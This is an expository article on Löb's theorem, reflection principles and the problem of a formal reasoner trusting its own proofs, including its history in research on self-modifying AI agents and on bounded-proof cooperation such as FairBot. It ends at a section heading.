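# Self-trust in formal reasoners: Löb's theorem and belief in one's own soundness

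## Formal reasoners, provability and soundness

A formal reasoner is a program, or an idealised agent, that accepts a statement when it has a proof of that statement from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Self-trust is the reasoner's further belief that whatever it proves is true. People rely on something like this belief about themselves whenever they leave a decision for tomorrow. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem which implies that a consistent reasoner with ordinary arithmetic and an ordinary notion of proof cannot accept the principle "whatever I prove is true" about itself.

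Löb proved his theorem to answer a question in pure logic that Leon Henkin had raised in 1952, about sentences that assert their own provability. The theorem entered the study of artificial intelligence much later, through self-modifying agents. An agent that rewrites its own code, or builds another agent to act in its place, has to judge reasoning that its successor (the rewritten or new agent) has not yet done. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. One consequence, which *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* credits to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is that a purely logical agent seems able to trust only agents with strictly weaker reasoning than its own, where trusting an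 agent means proving that its conclusions will be true. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

### A theory as a model of belief

To make the question exact, logicians represent the reasoner's beliefs as a theory, T, which is a set of axioms with rules of proof. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, and so whether a list of formulas is a proof. Finding a proof can be harder than checking one. A program can list a theory's proofs one after another, but if a sentence has no proof, the program may run forever without settling the question. Self-trust is appealing in large part because it would let the reasoner avoid that search.

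The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, such as x + 0 = x. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction is a schema, a pattern that yields a separate axiom for each formula put into it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can still recognise each one by its form.

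*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) quotes the logician Raymond Smullyan, who saw "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them. If we read "T proves φ" as "the reasoner believes φ", theorems about T become theorems about the reasoner. This reading idealises the reasoner considerably, because it counts as believing every theorem of T, including those it will never get round to proving, and has no degrees of belief. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats agents of this kind as the historical starting point, but studies agents that maximise expected utility. The advantage of the simple model is that we can say precisely what goes wrong in it.

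It also covers more than questions about numbers. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, the researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI that faces no uncertainty and knows the full description of its fixed environment, including itself. Every question about what will happen in such a world is a mathematical question. One commenter doubted that the real world is "the same kind of business as math". That is a fair objection, but an agent that cannot trust itself in this simple world is unlikely to find self-trust easier in a more complicated one.

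### Sentences about proofs

PA has symbols for numbers but none for sentences or proofs. Kurt Gödel got round this by coding sentences and proofs as numbers. Sider's course notes, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, assign each symbol a number, such as 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". The code for a string is the first prime raised to the number of the first symbol, times the second prime raised to the number of the second symbol, and so on. The sentence 0 = 0 then has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, and factorising 2430 gives the sentence back. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can have a code too. Any other mechanical scheme would work as well.

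Once sentences and proofs have numerical codes, "p is a proof of φ" becomes a relation between two numbers, which a formula of arithmetic can express. The sentence □φ is the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of φ in T. When more than one theory is involved, the notation is □_T φ. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that the box is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

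"T proves φ" is a fact about T, stated from outside, while □φ is a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not prove. A proof of φ likewise differs from a proof that φ is provable, and most of the trouble with self-trust comes from this difference. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* counts the distinction between the two proofs among the lessons of mathematical logic.

Coding also makes self-reference possible. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that T proves

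D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* relies on substitution. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x gives a sentence with property A". This formula has a code of its own, k. Now put the numeral for k into B(x) and let D be the result, B(k). According to D, putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k gives a sentence with property A. But the formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives D. T can carry out this calculation, so T proves the equivalence. D never has to contain its own code, which would be impossible in the usual schemes; it contains a recipe that leads back to D.

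If A is "is not provable", the lemma yields Gödel's sentence, which T proves equivalent to its own unprovability. If A is "is provable", it yields Henkin's sentence. Löb's proof uses a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then φ", for any sentence φ. Logicians often describe these sentences as speaking about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises treating this description with caution, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not the same meaning. The equivalence is enough to prove Löb's theorem.

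The proof needs three more facts about □, the derivability conditions. Löb gave them in their modern form, simplifying a clumsier list by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. (When the reasoner has proved something, it can prove that it is provable.)
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (The reasoner can prove that if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.)
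3. T proves □φ → □□φ. (The reasoner can prove that condition 1 holds of it, sentence by sentence.)

PA meets all three. For the first, a proof of φ has a code n, and PA can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. For the second, joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can describe this operation on codes. The third requires carrying out the argument for the first inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of what *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls "tedious tinkering".

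The first condition applies only to sentences that T has proved. It does not make φ → □φ a theorem for every φ, which would commit the reasoner to the view that every truth has a proof. Formulas unrelated to proof can also satisfy all three conditions. The textbook gives "x codes a sentence" as an example in an exercise. This matters when designing a reasoner because Löb's argument applies to any notion of belief that meets the conditions in a language with the diagonal lemma, whatever the designer intended. Many notions of belief meet them. Ahrenbach points out that KD45, the usual logic of belief in philosophy and game theory, already assumes that an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs and believes that it has those beliefs.

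### Consistent but false

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only sentences that are true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but the converse fails. The standard counterexample is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", written □_PA ⊥, where ⊥ is a refutable sentence such as 0 = 1.

If the enlarged theory proved a contradiction, PA alone would refute the extra axiom and so prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of PA's strength can do this. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, although its extra axiom is false. For each particular number, the enlarged theory proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves that some number does. These results don't contradict each other, because the theory never proves of any particular number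 that it codes such a proof. A reasoner with these beliefs would expect a program that searches for a contradiction in PA to halt eventually, however long it had already run.

The same reasoner also proves that its own theory is inconsistent, because that theory contains all the axioms of PA, and so any proof of 0 = 1 in PA is also a proof in the enlarged theory. Since it also proves that 0 = 1 is false, it refutes the statement "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Consistency alone is therefore a poor reason to rely on a reasoner's conclusions.

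Some properties of theories are stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. The false axiom above has the form "there is a number with such and such a property", where a computer can check the property for any given number. This is the simplest form a false theorem can take in a consistent PA-like theory. Such a sentence is called Σ₁, and its counterpart "every number has such and such a property" is called Π₁. Σₙ and Πₙ sentences have n alternating blocks of "there is" and "every" in front, starting with "there is" for Σₙ and "every" for Πₙ. A theory is n-consistent if it stays consistent when one adds every true Πₙ sentence to it, or equivalently, if it proves no false Σₙ sentence. So if a 1-consistent theory proves that a program halts, the program does halt, even if some of the theory's more complicated theorems are false.

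### What self-trust would add

A single sentence, ¬□⊥, is enough to express consistency. Soundness does not fit into one. "Every sentence that T proves is true" requires a formula that holds of the codes of exactly the true sentences, and Alfred Tarski showed that the language of arithmetic has no such formula. The usual substitute is a schema, as with induction: for every sentence φ, take

□φ → φ.

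This is the soundness schema for T. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way to write ¬□⊥, so consistency is one instance of the schema. A reflection principle is any statement or schema expressing that the theorems of a given theory, or some class of them, are true. The soundness schema is one such principle, and it becomes a self-trust axiom when T itself contains it. Writing trust as a schema has a drawback, which Christiano noticed when he tried to formalise an agent's confidence in itself. The agent has only particular cases to reason about, and no explicit statement that it is reliable.

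A reasoner that has seen a proof of φ may assert φ. With the self-trust that the schema expresses, it could also assert φ after learning only that a proof exists, perhaps because another machine found one and discarded it.

A rule that permits inferring φ from □φ is weaker than the conditional □φ → φ. Adding the rule to PA is harmless, because if PA is sound and proves □φ, then a proof of φ exists, and the rule yields no new theorems. But the rule applies only once □φ has been established. A reasoner has to decide whether to rely on its future conclusions before it knows whether a proof of φ will be found, and at that point it can use the conditional but not the rule.

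In Christiano's example, from the discussion under his post, an agent consults its deduction engine, a program that proves mathematical statements, and learns that opening box B would kill it while box A holds a nickel. It opens box A. Suppose the agent had first asked whether to use the engine at all, since a random guess would save energy. To conclude that the engine is worth running, the agent seems to need the statement "if I deduce that box A is better, then box A is better". This is an instance of □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this statement would also prove that box A is better, whatever was in the boxes. If it also proved the matching statement for box B, it would prove that each box is better than the other.

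A commenter objected that the agent needs no such statement. It can deduce that guessing would lead to bad results and keep the engine, without certifying the engine first, just as it chooses a box without doing so. The objection works if the agent can make that deduction on the spot, but doing so uses the energy that guessing would have saved. If the agent must commit before making the deduction, it needs some general reason to expect that the answer will be right. Another commenter noted that the agent can at least prove that a random guesser makes mistakes, and cannot prove this of its own engine. Christiano replied that deduction uses energy, so the agent does better to switch off an engine that does not help. Failing to prove that the engine is bad gives the agent no reason to spend energy running it.

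The engine in this example trusts itself with complete certainty about whatever the boxes may contain. A proposal for self-trust can weaken this in any of three ways. The reasoner might trust an earlier version of itself or a weaker system instead. It might extend that trust only to sentences of a simple logical form, or only to those with short proofs. Or it might be less than certain; Christiano asked what would happen to Löb's theorem if the agent were only 99% confident of its own correctness.

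## Testing a self-trust axiom with Löb's theorem

Henkin asked whether T proves the Henkin sentence H, for which H ↔ □H is a theorem. A consistent T cannot prove Gödel's sentence, because a proof would lead to a contradiction, but no similar argument settles whether T proves H. Either answer looks coherent for a sound T, since H is true if T proves it and false otherwise.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula that expresses provability. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) recounts that Kreisel constructed formulas that give different answers. For an artificial example, let P(x) be "x codes a sentence that has a proof in T, and that sentence is not 0 = 1". If T is consistent, P holds of exactly the theorems of T, just as ordinary provability does. But T refutes P(⌜0 = 1⌝), because of the second half of the formula, and also refutes 0 = 1, so it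 proves the two equivalent. With P as the provability formula, 0 = 1 is therefore a Henkin sentence that T refutes.

Löb answered in 1955 by identifying natural conditions, now called the three derivability conditions, under which T proves every Henkin sentence. The formula P fails the second condition, because T could prove that P respects implication only by proving its own consistency. Kreisel later reversed his position and proposed that a formula should count as a provability predicate only if T can prove conditions like Löb's for it.

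Löb's argument established more than Henkin had asked for:

> If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Since H ↔ □H contains the implication □H → H, T proves H by Löb's theorem. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) presents the answer to Henkin's question as a corollary of that theorem.

### The proof

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L such that T proves

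L ↔ (□L → φ).

The derivation below follows the philosopher Graham Priest's essay in Inference (2021). Every line is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | one half of the equivalence |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | condition 1, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | condition 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | condition 2 again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
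| 6 | □L → (□L → □φ) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | line 6, with the repeated premise dropped |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □L → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 11 | □L | condition 1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 do not use the assumption, so T proves □L → □φ for any φ. They show that a proof of L can be turned into a proof of φ. From a proof of L, one can derive □L → φ. Checking the proof of L by calculation also yields a proof of □L, and φ follows from the two.

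The derivation uses self-trust only at line 8, to go from "φ is provable" to φ. T has then proved □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. Since T has proved L, it can also prove that L is provable, and φ follows. The derivation doesn't depend on what φ is about.

This argument can also be formalised within T, which gives □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Ahrenbach states the theorem in this form.

### The resemblance to Curry's paradox

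The proof looks suspicious because it closely resembles Curry's paradox, an argument that must be wrong, which Haskell Curry published in 1942. The paradox assumes that True(X) ↔ X holds for every sentence X, where True(X) means "X is true". Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then A". The assumption gives True(C) → (True(C) → A). Dropping the repeated premise, which is called contraction, leaves True(C) → A. This is C itself, so C is true, and therefore A. The same argument works for any sentence A, including Priest's example, "Julius Caesar was a frog".

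Löb's proof has the same outline as Curry's argument. It starts from a sentence of the same form, uses contraction at line 7, and finishes with modus ponens, the inference from X and X → Y to Y. But Curry's argument can pass freely between True(X) and X, while Löb's proof can pass from X to □X only when X is a theorem, and from □φ to φ only because of the assumption at line 8. Without that assumption, the proof stops at line 7 without a paradox.

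The usual diagnosis is that Löb's proof is sound and the principle about truth is wrong. This fits Tarski's result that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If it could, the diagonal lemma would supply Curry's sentence, and arithmetic would prove every sentence.

Priest finds this diagnosis too quick. Those who reject the unrestricted principle about truth hold that some of its instances are not true, whereas every instance of □φ → φ is true if arithmetic is sound. He argues that since axioms are supposed to capture the truths of their subject, one should expect some axiom system for arithmetic to prove all these instances. Löb's proof would have to fail in that system, and the candidates for the faulty step are contraction and modus ponens. Few people have studied arithmetic without contraction, and Priest suspects that it would lose many standard results.

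He sees more promise in giving up modus ponens. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Some arithmetics based on such logics prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □φ → φ, without proving every sentence. They also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation. In 2021 nobody knew whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

This trade-off is bad for a reasoner that wants to rely on its own proofs. The reasoner needs modus ponens to get from □φ and □φ → φ to φ, so if modus ponens is unreliable, it can have the self-trust axiom and still be unable to use it. A proof of φ also wouldn't rule out a proof of its negation.

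### Gödel's theorem as one instance

Let φ be ⊥. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □⊥ → ⊥, then T proves ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ expresses the consistency of T, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Here L is Gödel's sentence, because □L → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□L.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and many people will find this proof easier to remember. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which means that T has no proof of φ. But if T has no proof of φ, then T plus ¬φ is consistent, and T proves this implication. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which can happen only if T already proves φ.

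The LessWrong post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* treats the theorem as a close counterpart of Gödel's. Its title is correct, but Gödel's result already rules out a proof of the whole soundness schema, because consistency is one instance of it. Löb's theorem is useful as a test because it decides every instance separately. If T proves φ, then it trivially proves □φ → φ, since a conditional with a proved second half is itself provable. If T does not prove φ, then it does not prove □φ → φ either, so the only instances T can prove are ones that add no new theorems.

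### Trusting T and trusting the enlarged system

Suppose a designer starts with a sound theory T and wants to add the principle that whatever the reasoner proves is true. The designer can write this principle in two ways, which differ only in the theory that the box describes.

One way is to add, for every sentence φ, the axiom

□_T φ → φ.

We call the result T₁. The box still describes proofs in the original T, which cannot use the new axioms. Since T is sound, every new axiom is true. The rules of proof preserve truth, so T₁ is also sound. It is stronger than T because it proves that T is consistent.

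Löb's theorem does not apply here, because T₁ trusts T, not itself. To see where the proof fails, let L be a sentence equivalent to □_T L → φ. T proves line 7, □_T L → □_T φ, and the new axiom gives T₁ lines 9 and 10, so T₁ proves L. Line 11 would now require □_T L, the statement that T proves L. But the proof of L used an axiom that T lacks, so condition 1 yields only the statement that T₁ proves L. If we define L with the box for T₁ instead, the proof fails earlier, because line 7 then ends with "φ is provable in T₁" and the new axiom applies only to provability in T.

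The other way is to add, for every φ, the axiom

□_T* φ → φ,

where T* is T together with all these axioms. The box now describes proofs that may use the self-trust axiom itself. This may look like an illegitimate circle, but the method behind the diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such axioms. The description of T* inside each axiom is a recipe that leads back to the full set, and a computer can still recognise every axiom by its form. Nothing is wrong with the definition, and T* satisfies the derivability conditions. It also proves □_T* φ → φ for every φ, since these are its axioms. By Löb's theorem, it proves every sentence.

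If φ is 0 = 1, the sentence L is equivalent to "L has no proof in T*". By line 7, T* proves that if it proves L, it also proves 0 = 1. The self-trust axiom, which was meant to guarantee consistency, rules out a proof of 0 = 1, so T* proves that L has no proof. This is equivalent to L, so T* also proves L. By checking that proof, T* can prove that L is provable, which contradicts its earlier result. It therefore proves 0 = 1, so the self-trust axiom has made T* inconsistent.

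The trouble with the self-trust axiom extends beyond consistency to statements such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the reasoner has neither proved nor disproved it. The axiom includes the modest-sounding claim, "If I ever prove Goldbach's conjecture, it will be true." Let L be equivalent to "if L is provable in T*, then Goldbach's conjecture holds". Lines 1 to 7 show that a proof of L would yield a proof of the conjecture. By the self-trust axiom, the conjecture would then be true. So if L is provable, the conjecture holds, which is equivalent to L. L is therefore provable, and the conjecture follows. The proof uses no facts about even numbers or primes, so the same argument proves that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

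A single axiom of this kind is enough to cause harm. If the designer adds only the instance for Goldbach's conjecture, and the box describes the system that includes this axiom, then the system proves the conjecture. The system may remain consistent, and may remain sound if the conjecture is true. But its proof gives no evidence for the conjecture, and it would have proved the negation if the designer had chosen the instance for the negation. If the box instead describes the original T, adding the instance for Goldbach's conjecture is harmless whenever T is sound.

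To judge a proposal for self-trust, one should therefore ask whether the proofs that the new axiom covers may use that axiom. This can be unclear from the wording. For example, "Whatever my current code proves is true" may refer to T when someone writes it, but to T* once the sentence becomes part of the code.

### What Löb's theorem does not imply

If T is sound, every instance of □φ → φ is true, even though T proves few of them. If T does not prove φ, then □φ is false and the conditional holds automatically; if T does prove φ, then φ is true because T is sound. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is a true statement of combinatorics that PA cannot prove. We can see that "If PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then it is true" is correct, but PA cannot prove this conditional.

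The theorem also gives no reason to think that T is unsound. It limits what T can prove about its own proofs, and a sound theory may well be unable to prove its own soundness. Someone outside T may trust it for other reasons, such as a long record of use with no known errors. We get T₁ by writing that trust down as axioms.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. This does not mean that □φ → φ itself implies φ. Eliezer Yudkowsky set a puzzle about this difference in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, a post of August 2008. By the deduction theorem of classical logic, if we can prove B by assuming A, then A → B is a theorem. Applying this to Löb's theorem seems to give (□C → C) → C for every sentence C. That implies ¬□C → C, so every unprovable statement would be true. For example, 2 = 1 would be true because it can't be proved. Yudkowsky asked readers to find the exact flaw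 in this argument.

Two commenters, Larry D'Anna and Douglas Knight, located the flaw at the eighth step of the cartoon's proof, which corresponds to line 11 in the table above. Condition 1 lets us pass from L to □L only when T proves L. If □C → C is only a hypothesis, then T proves L only under that hypothesis, so □L does not follow. D'Anna also gave a simpler explanation, that Löb's theorem converts one proof in PA into another and does not derive C from □C → C. Another commenter preferred this explanation and asked why anyone should have to look inside the proof of a valid theorem for the flaw in a bad argument. The two explanations agree, but locating the step also connects the puzzle to T₁. Adding □_T C → C to T as a hypothesis is the same as adding it as an axiom, and either way the box still refers to provability in T alone.

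If the puzzle's false conclusion were true and T proved ¬□C → C with 2 = 1 as C, then T would prove that 2 = 1 is provable, and so that T is inconsistent. As one commenter pointed out, a consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency, as PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" does. But nobody should want a reasoner to believe that it is inconsistent.

### How the theorem reached self-modifying AI

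Yudkowsky's post introduced the theorem to many people thinking about AI. He and Marcello Herreshoff had drawn the proof as a cartoon to see its truth at a glance. The cartoon presents PA as a friend whose statements about numbers have always been true. It then considers whether PA also claims to be sound, which would be a better reason to trust it than past experience. The post mentions AI only in a parenthetical remark that a system's inability to trust a proof system isomorphic to itself "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs".

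A program that replaces its proof checker with an equivalent one can prove the same theorems as before, but it cannot prove that the replacement's theorems are true. According to *Löb's theorem*, a discussion on LessWrong, this difficulty was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became less important after the discovery of the Garrabrant inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

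Readers have mostly disputed the post's one-sentence summary, that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". An early commenter objected to the word "soundness", arguing that a formal system has no access to truth beyond how its symbols behave under logical operations, so the theorem can concern only that behaviour. This caution is reasonable, but the schema □φ → φ needs no formula for truth because it uses φ itself, which is a statement about numbers.

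In 2023 another reader asked, in *Why do the Sequences say that “Löb’s Theorem shows that a mathematical…”*, why Yudkowsky made this claim, since Löb's theorem does not directly state it. (The Sequences are his collected posts from those years.) The theorem concerns one sentence at a time and never mentions inconsistency. To derive the claim, we have to read "assert its own soundness" as "prove □φ → φ for every φ", where □ means provability in the same system that is doing the proving. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 then gives the inconsistency. The claim is therefore correct for T*, but a reader who applies it to T₁ will wrongly conclude that a system cannot endorse PA.

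Yudkowsky drew a broader lesson two days after the cartoon, in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*. The post's 2012 rerun summarises it as advice to trust thoughts because trustworthy rules generated them, not because they are one's own. The summary presents this only as an analogy, and the theorem supports nothing stronger, since people's confidence in their own judgement rarely rests on proof.

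A later commenter on the cartoon post tried to find a way around the theorem for an older proposal of Yudkowsky's, from the SL4 mailing list, in which a program rewrites its own verifier. As the commenter understood the proposal, the old verifier must prove, for every statement C of interest, that if the new verifier proves C, then C. When the two verifiers are logically equivalent, this is a self-trust schema, and Löb's theorem blocks it. The commenter suggested replacing "there is a proof of C" with "t is a proof of C", where t is a specific proof.

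The replacement avoids Löb's theorem. For any particular t, T can compute whether t codes a proof of C. If it does, T can prove C by copying that proof; if it does not, T can refute the premise. Either way, T proves "if t is a proof of C, then C". But the program gains little, because it must have t before it can use the conditional. The general statement, "for every t, if t is a proof of C, then C", is equivalent to the original □C → C. The commenter also imagined a procedure for converting each of the new verifier's proofs into one that the old verifier accepts. This would be useful when the two use different formats, but the program would still need a proof to convert.

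### Limiting the length of proofs

Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. For any one fixed k and φ, T proves □ₖφ → φ, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. There are finitely many texts of at most k characters, so a proof in T can check them all. If one is a proof of φ, T proves φ; if none is, T proves ¬□ₖφ. Either way, T proves □ₖφ → φ. But this proof may be enormously longer than k characters, and the reasoner has to do the whole search before it can trust the result.

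A designer will want a single proof that the reasoner can trust itself whatever its budget. If φ does not depend on the budget, the original theorem already excludes this, because "For every k, if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ. The two are equivalent because every proof has some length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends this result to claims that change with the budget, such as "option A is best for an agent that can search k characters".

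In his theorem, p(k) is a formula about a number k, and f(k) is a computable limit on proof length that grows fast enough as k grows. If T proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold k̂ such that T proves p(k) for every k > k̂. So if an agent can prove, for all budgets at once, that it is right whenever it proves option A best within its budget, then it can prove that option A is best for every sufficiently large budget. As in the unlimited case, the conclusion does not depend on the merits of option A.

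The proof follows Löb's, with an account of how many characters each step costs. Combining a proof of an implication of length a with a proof of its first half of length b gives a proof of length a + b plus a constant. Proving that a given proof exists costs more. Critch writes ℰ(k) for a bound on the characters needed to prove that some sentence has a proof of at most k characters. In place of L he uses a formula ψ(k), equivalent to

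□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k),

where g(k) is a smaller limit than f(k). He chooses g so that verifying a proof of length g(k), and then combining the pieces, still fits within f(k) once k is large. This reproduces line 9 of the original proof, and with it ψ(k) for all large k.

Line 11 of the argument requires a *short* proof of ψ(k). The limit does not prevent this, because T has already proved ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Applying that proof to a particular k only requires adding the number at the end, which takes about log k characters in binary. For large k, g(k) exceeds the length of the resulting proof, so ψ(k) has a proof within its limit and p(k) follows. f grows "fast enough" if, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of ℰ(c log k). A reasoner that can use proofs of up to k characters should meet this requirement easily.

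Critch's main application shows that the result depends little on an infinite search. It concerns a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large, even though each might seem to wait for the other until both reach the limit and defect. Critch reports that all of the several dozen mathematicians and computer scientists he asked at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". FairBot is written to cooperate if it finds a proof of p(k), so T proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, and the bounded theorem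 yields p(k) for large k.

In this game, the conditional is true because the program acts on the proof, which makes the proof's conclusion true. Nothing similar makes Goldbach's conjecture true or puts a nickel in a box. A reasoner that assumes the conditional for such statements is still guaranteed a proof, but the conclusion may be false.

The bounded theorem assumes that a system can check its own proofs efficiently. Critch estimated that ℰ would grow only linearly for practical theorem provers, but he did not prove this for a particular system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a polynomial bound for PA with two added constants for the actions in a game. If φ has a proof of at most ℓ characters, then the system proves this fact with a proof whose length is at most polynomial in ℓ. This bound is weaker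 than a linear one, but it suffices because any fixed power of log k is eventually smaller than k.

Their version of the theorem also limits the length of the resulting proofs. If the system proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then φ(k) has a proof of at most k characters for all k above a possibly larger number. A reasoner with a large enough budget therefore has an unwarranted proof within the limit meant to protect it. Duclaux and colleagues checked their framework in the proof assistant Lean.

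## Trusting an earlier system: reflection principles and their strength

Löb's theorem rules out T*, which trusts itself, but not T₁, which trusts only the original T. A designer can therefore fall back on letting the reasoner trust an earlier system. How much the reasoner gains depends on which reflection principle the designer uses to express that trust. The soundness schema is one of several, and some of the others are much stronger.

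| Principle | Formula | What the reasoner may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | ¬□_T ⊥ | T proves no contradiction |
| Soundness schema, or local reflection | □_T φ → φ, for each sentence φ | φ, on learning that T proves φ |
| Σₙ reflection | for every Σₙ sentence φ, □_T φ → Trueₙ(φ) | all Σₙ theorems of T are true |
| Uniform reflection | ∀x (□_T φ(ẋ) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) | φ holds of every number, on learning that T proves every case |
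| Global reflection | for every sentence φ, □_T φ → True(φ) | all theorems of T are true |

### What each principle adds

A reasoner that accepts only that T is consistent (¬□_T ⊥) can already accept any Π₁ theorem of T. For example, suppose T proved Goldbach's conjecture and the conjecture were false. Some even number would then be a counterexample, T could verify this by calculation, and T would be inconsistent. De Coster (2021), in *Axiomatic Truth Theories and Reflection Principles*, proves that over PA the consistency of T is equivalent to reflection for Π₁ sentences.

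The same pattern holds at every level. As Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state it, the following are equivalent for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic:

- T is n-consistent (consistent with every true Πₙ sentence);
- T is Σₙ-sound (every Σₙ theorem is true);
- T is Πₙ₊₁-sound (every Πₙ₊₁ theorem is true).

If T proves a false Σₙ sentence, the negation is a true Πₙ sentence that contradicts T. Conversely, if a true Πₙ sentence contradicts T, T proves its negation, which is a false Σₙ sentence. Σₙ-soundness also extends to Πₙ₊₁ sentences. Suppose T proves "for every y, ψ(y)", where ψ is Σₙ. T then proves ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on, which are all true because T is Σₙ-sound, so the general statement is true.

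Each level can be expressed as a single sentence. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for the whole language of arithmetic, but for each n there is a formula, Trueₙ, that defines truth for Σₙ sentences.

The soundness schema has no such limit on complexity, and no single arithmetical sentence can replace it. If a sentence σ, consistent with T, implied every instance of the schema, it would imply □_T ¬σ → ¬σ. Since T plus σ has σ as an axiom, it would then prove ¬□_T ¬σ, which expresses the consistency of T plus σ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

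The schema is weak in another respect. Each instance that T does not already prove follows from a single true Π₁ sentence, ¬□_T φ, so the schema adds nothing beyond what follows from true statements of the form "T does not prove φ". De Coster takes this argument from the logician Solomon Feferman.

These statements are not enough to show that a sound T is 1-consistent. Suppose that T plus a true Π₁ sentence π proved T to be 1-consistent. A 1-consistent theory is consistent with every true Π₁ sentence, so T plus π would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The soundness schema therefore does not imply Σ₁ reflection. Σₙ reflection does not imply the schema either, because it is a single sentence. A designer who wants both needs uniform reflection.

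Uniform reflection has an instance for every formula φ(x) with a free variable. The dot in φ(ẋ) means that the box applies, for each number x, to the sentence with the numeral for x in place of the variable. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, gives an equivalent form:

∀x □_T φ(ẋ) → ∀x φ(x).

In words, if T proves every case, then every case holds. For any particular text t, T proves "if t is a proof of C, then C", and even a weak theory can show that T always does so. Applying Kolmakov's form to these conditionals yields "for every t and x, if t is a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)", which is uniform reflection, the original form. A reasoner gains little from the conditionals about specific proofs until it is allowed to generalise over t.

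Global reflection puts all of this trust into one statement, which Christiano found he lacked when he had only a schema. It requires a new predicate, True, with its own axioms. De Coster compares two sets of such axioms. One set, TB, contains "φ is true if and only if φ" for each arithmetical sentence φ, and it is too weak to derive general claims about truth. The other, CT, describes how the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts. CT yields general claims, but it also proves arithmetical statements that PA cannot, so a designer who adopts it accepts new assumptions about numbers.

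### The reflection rule

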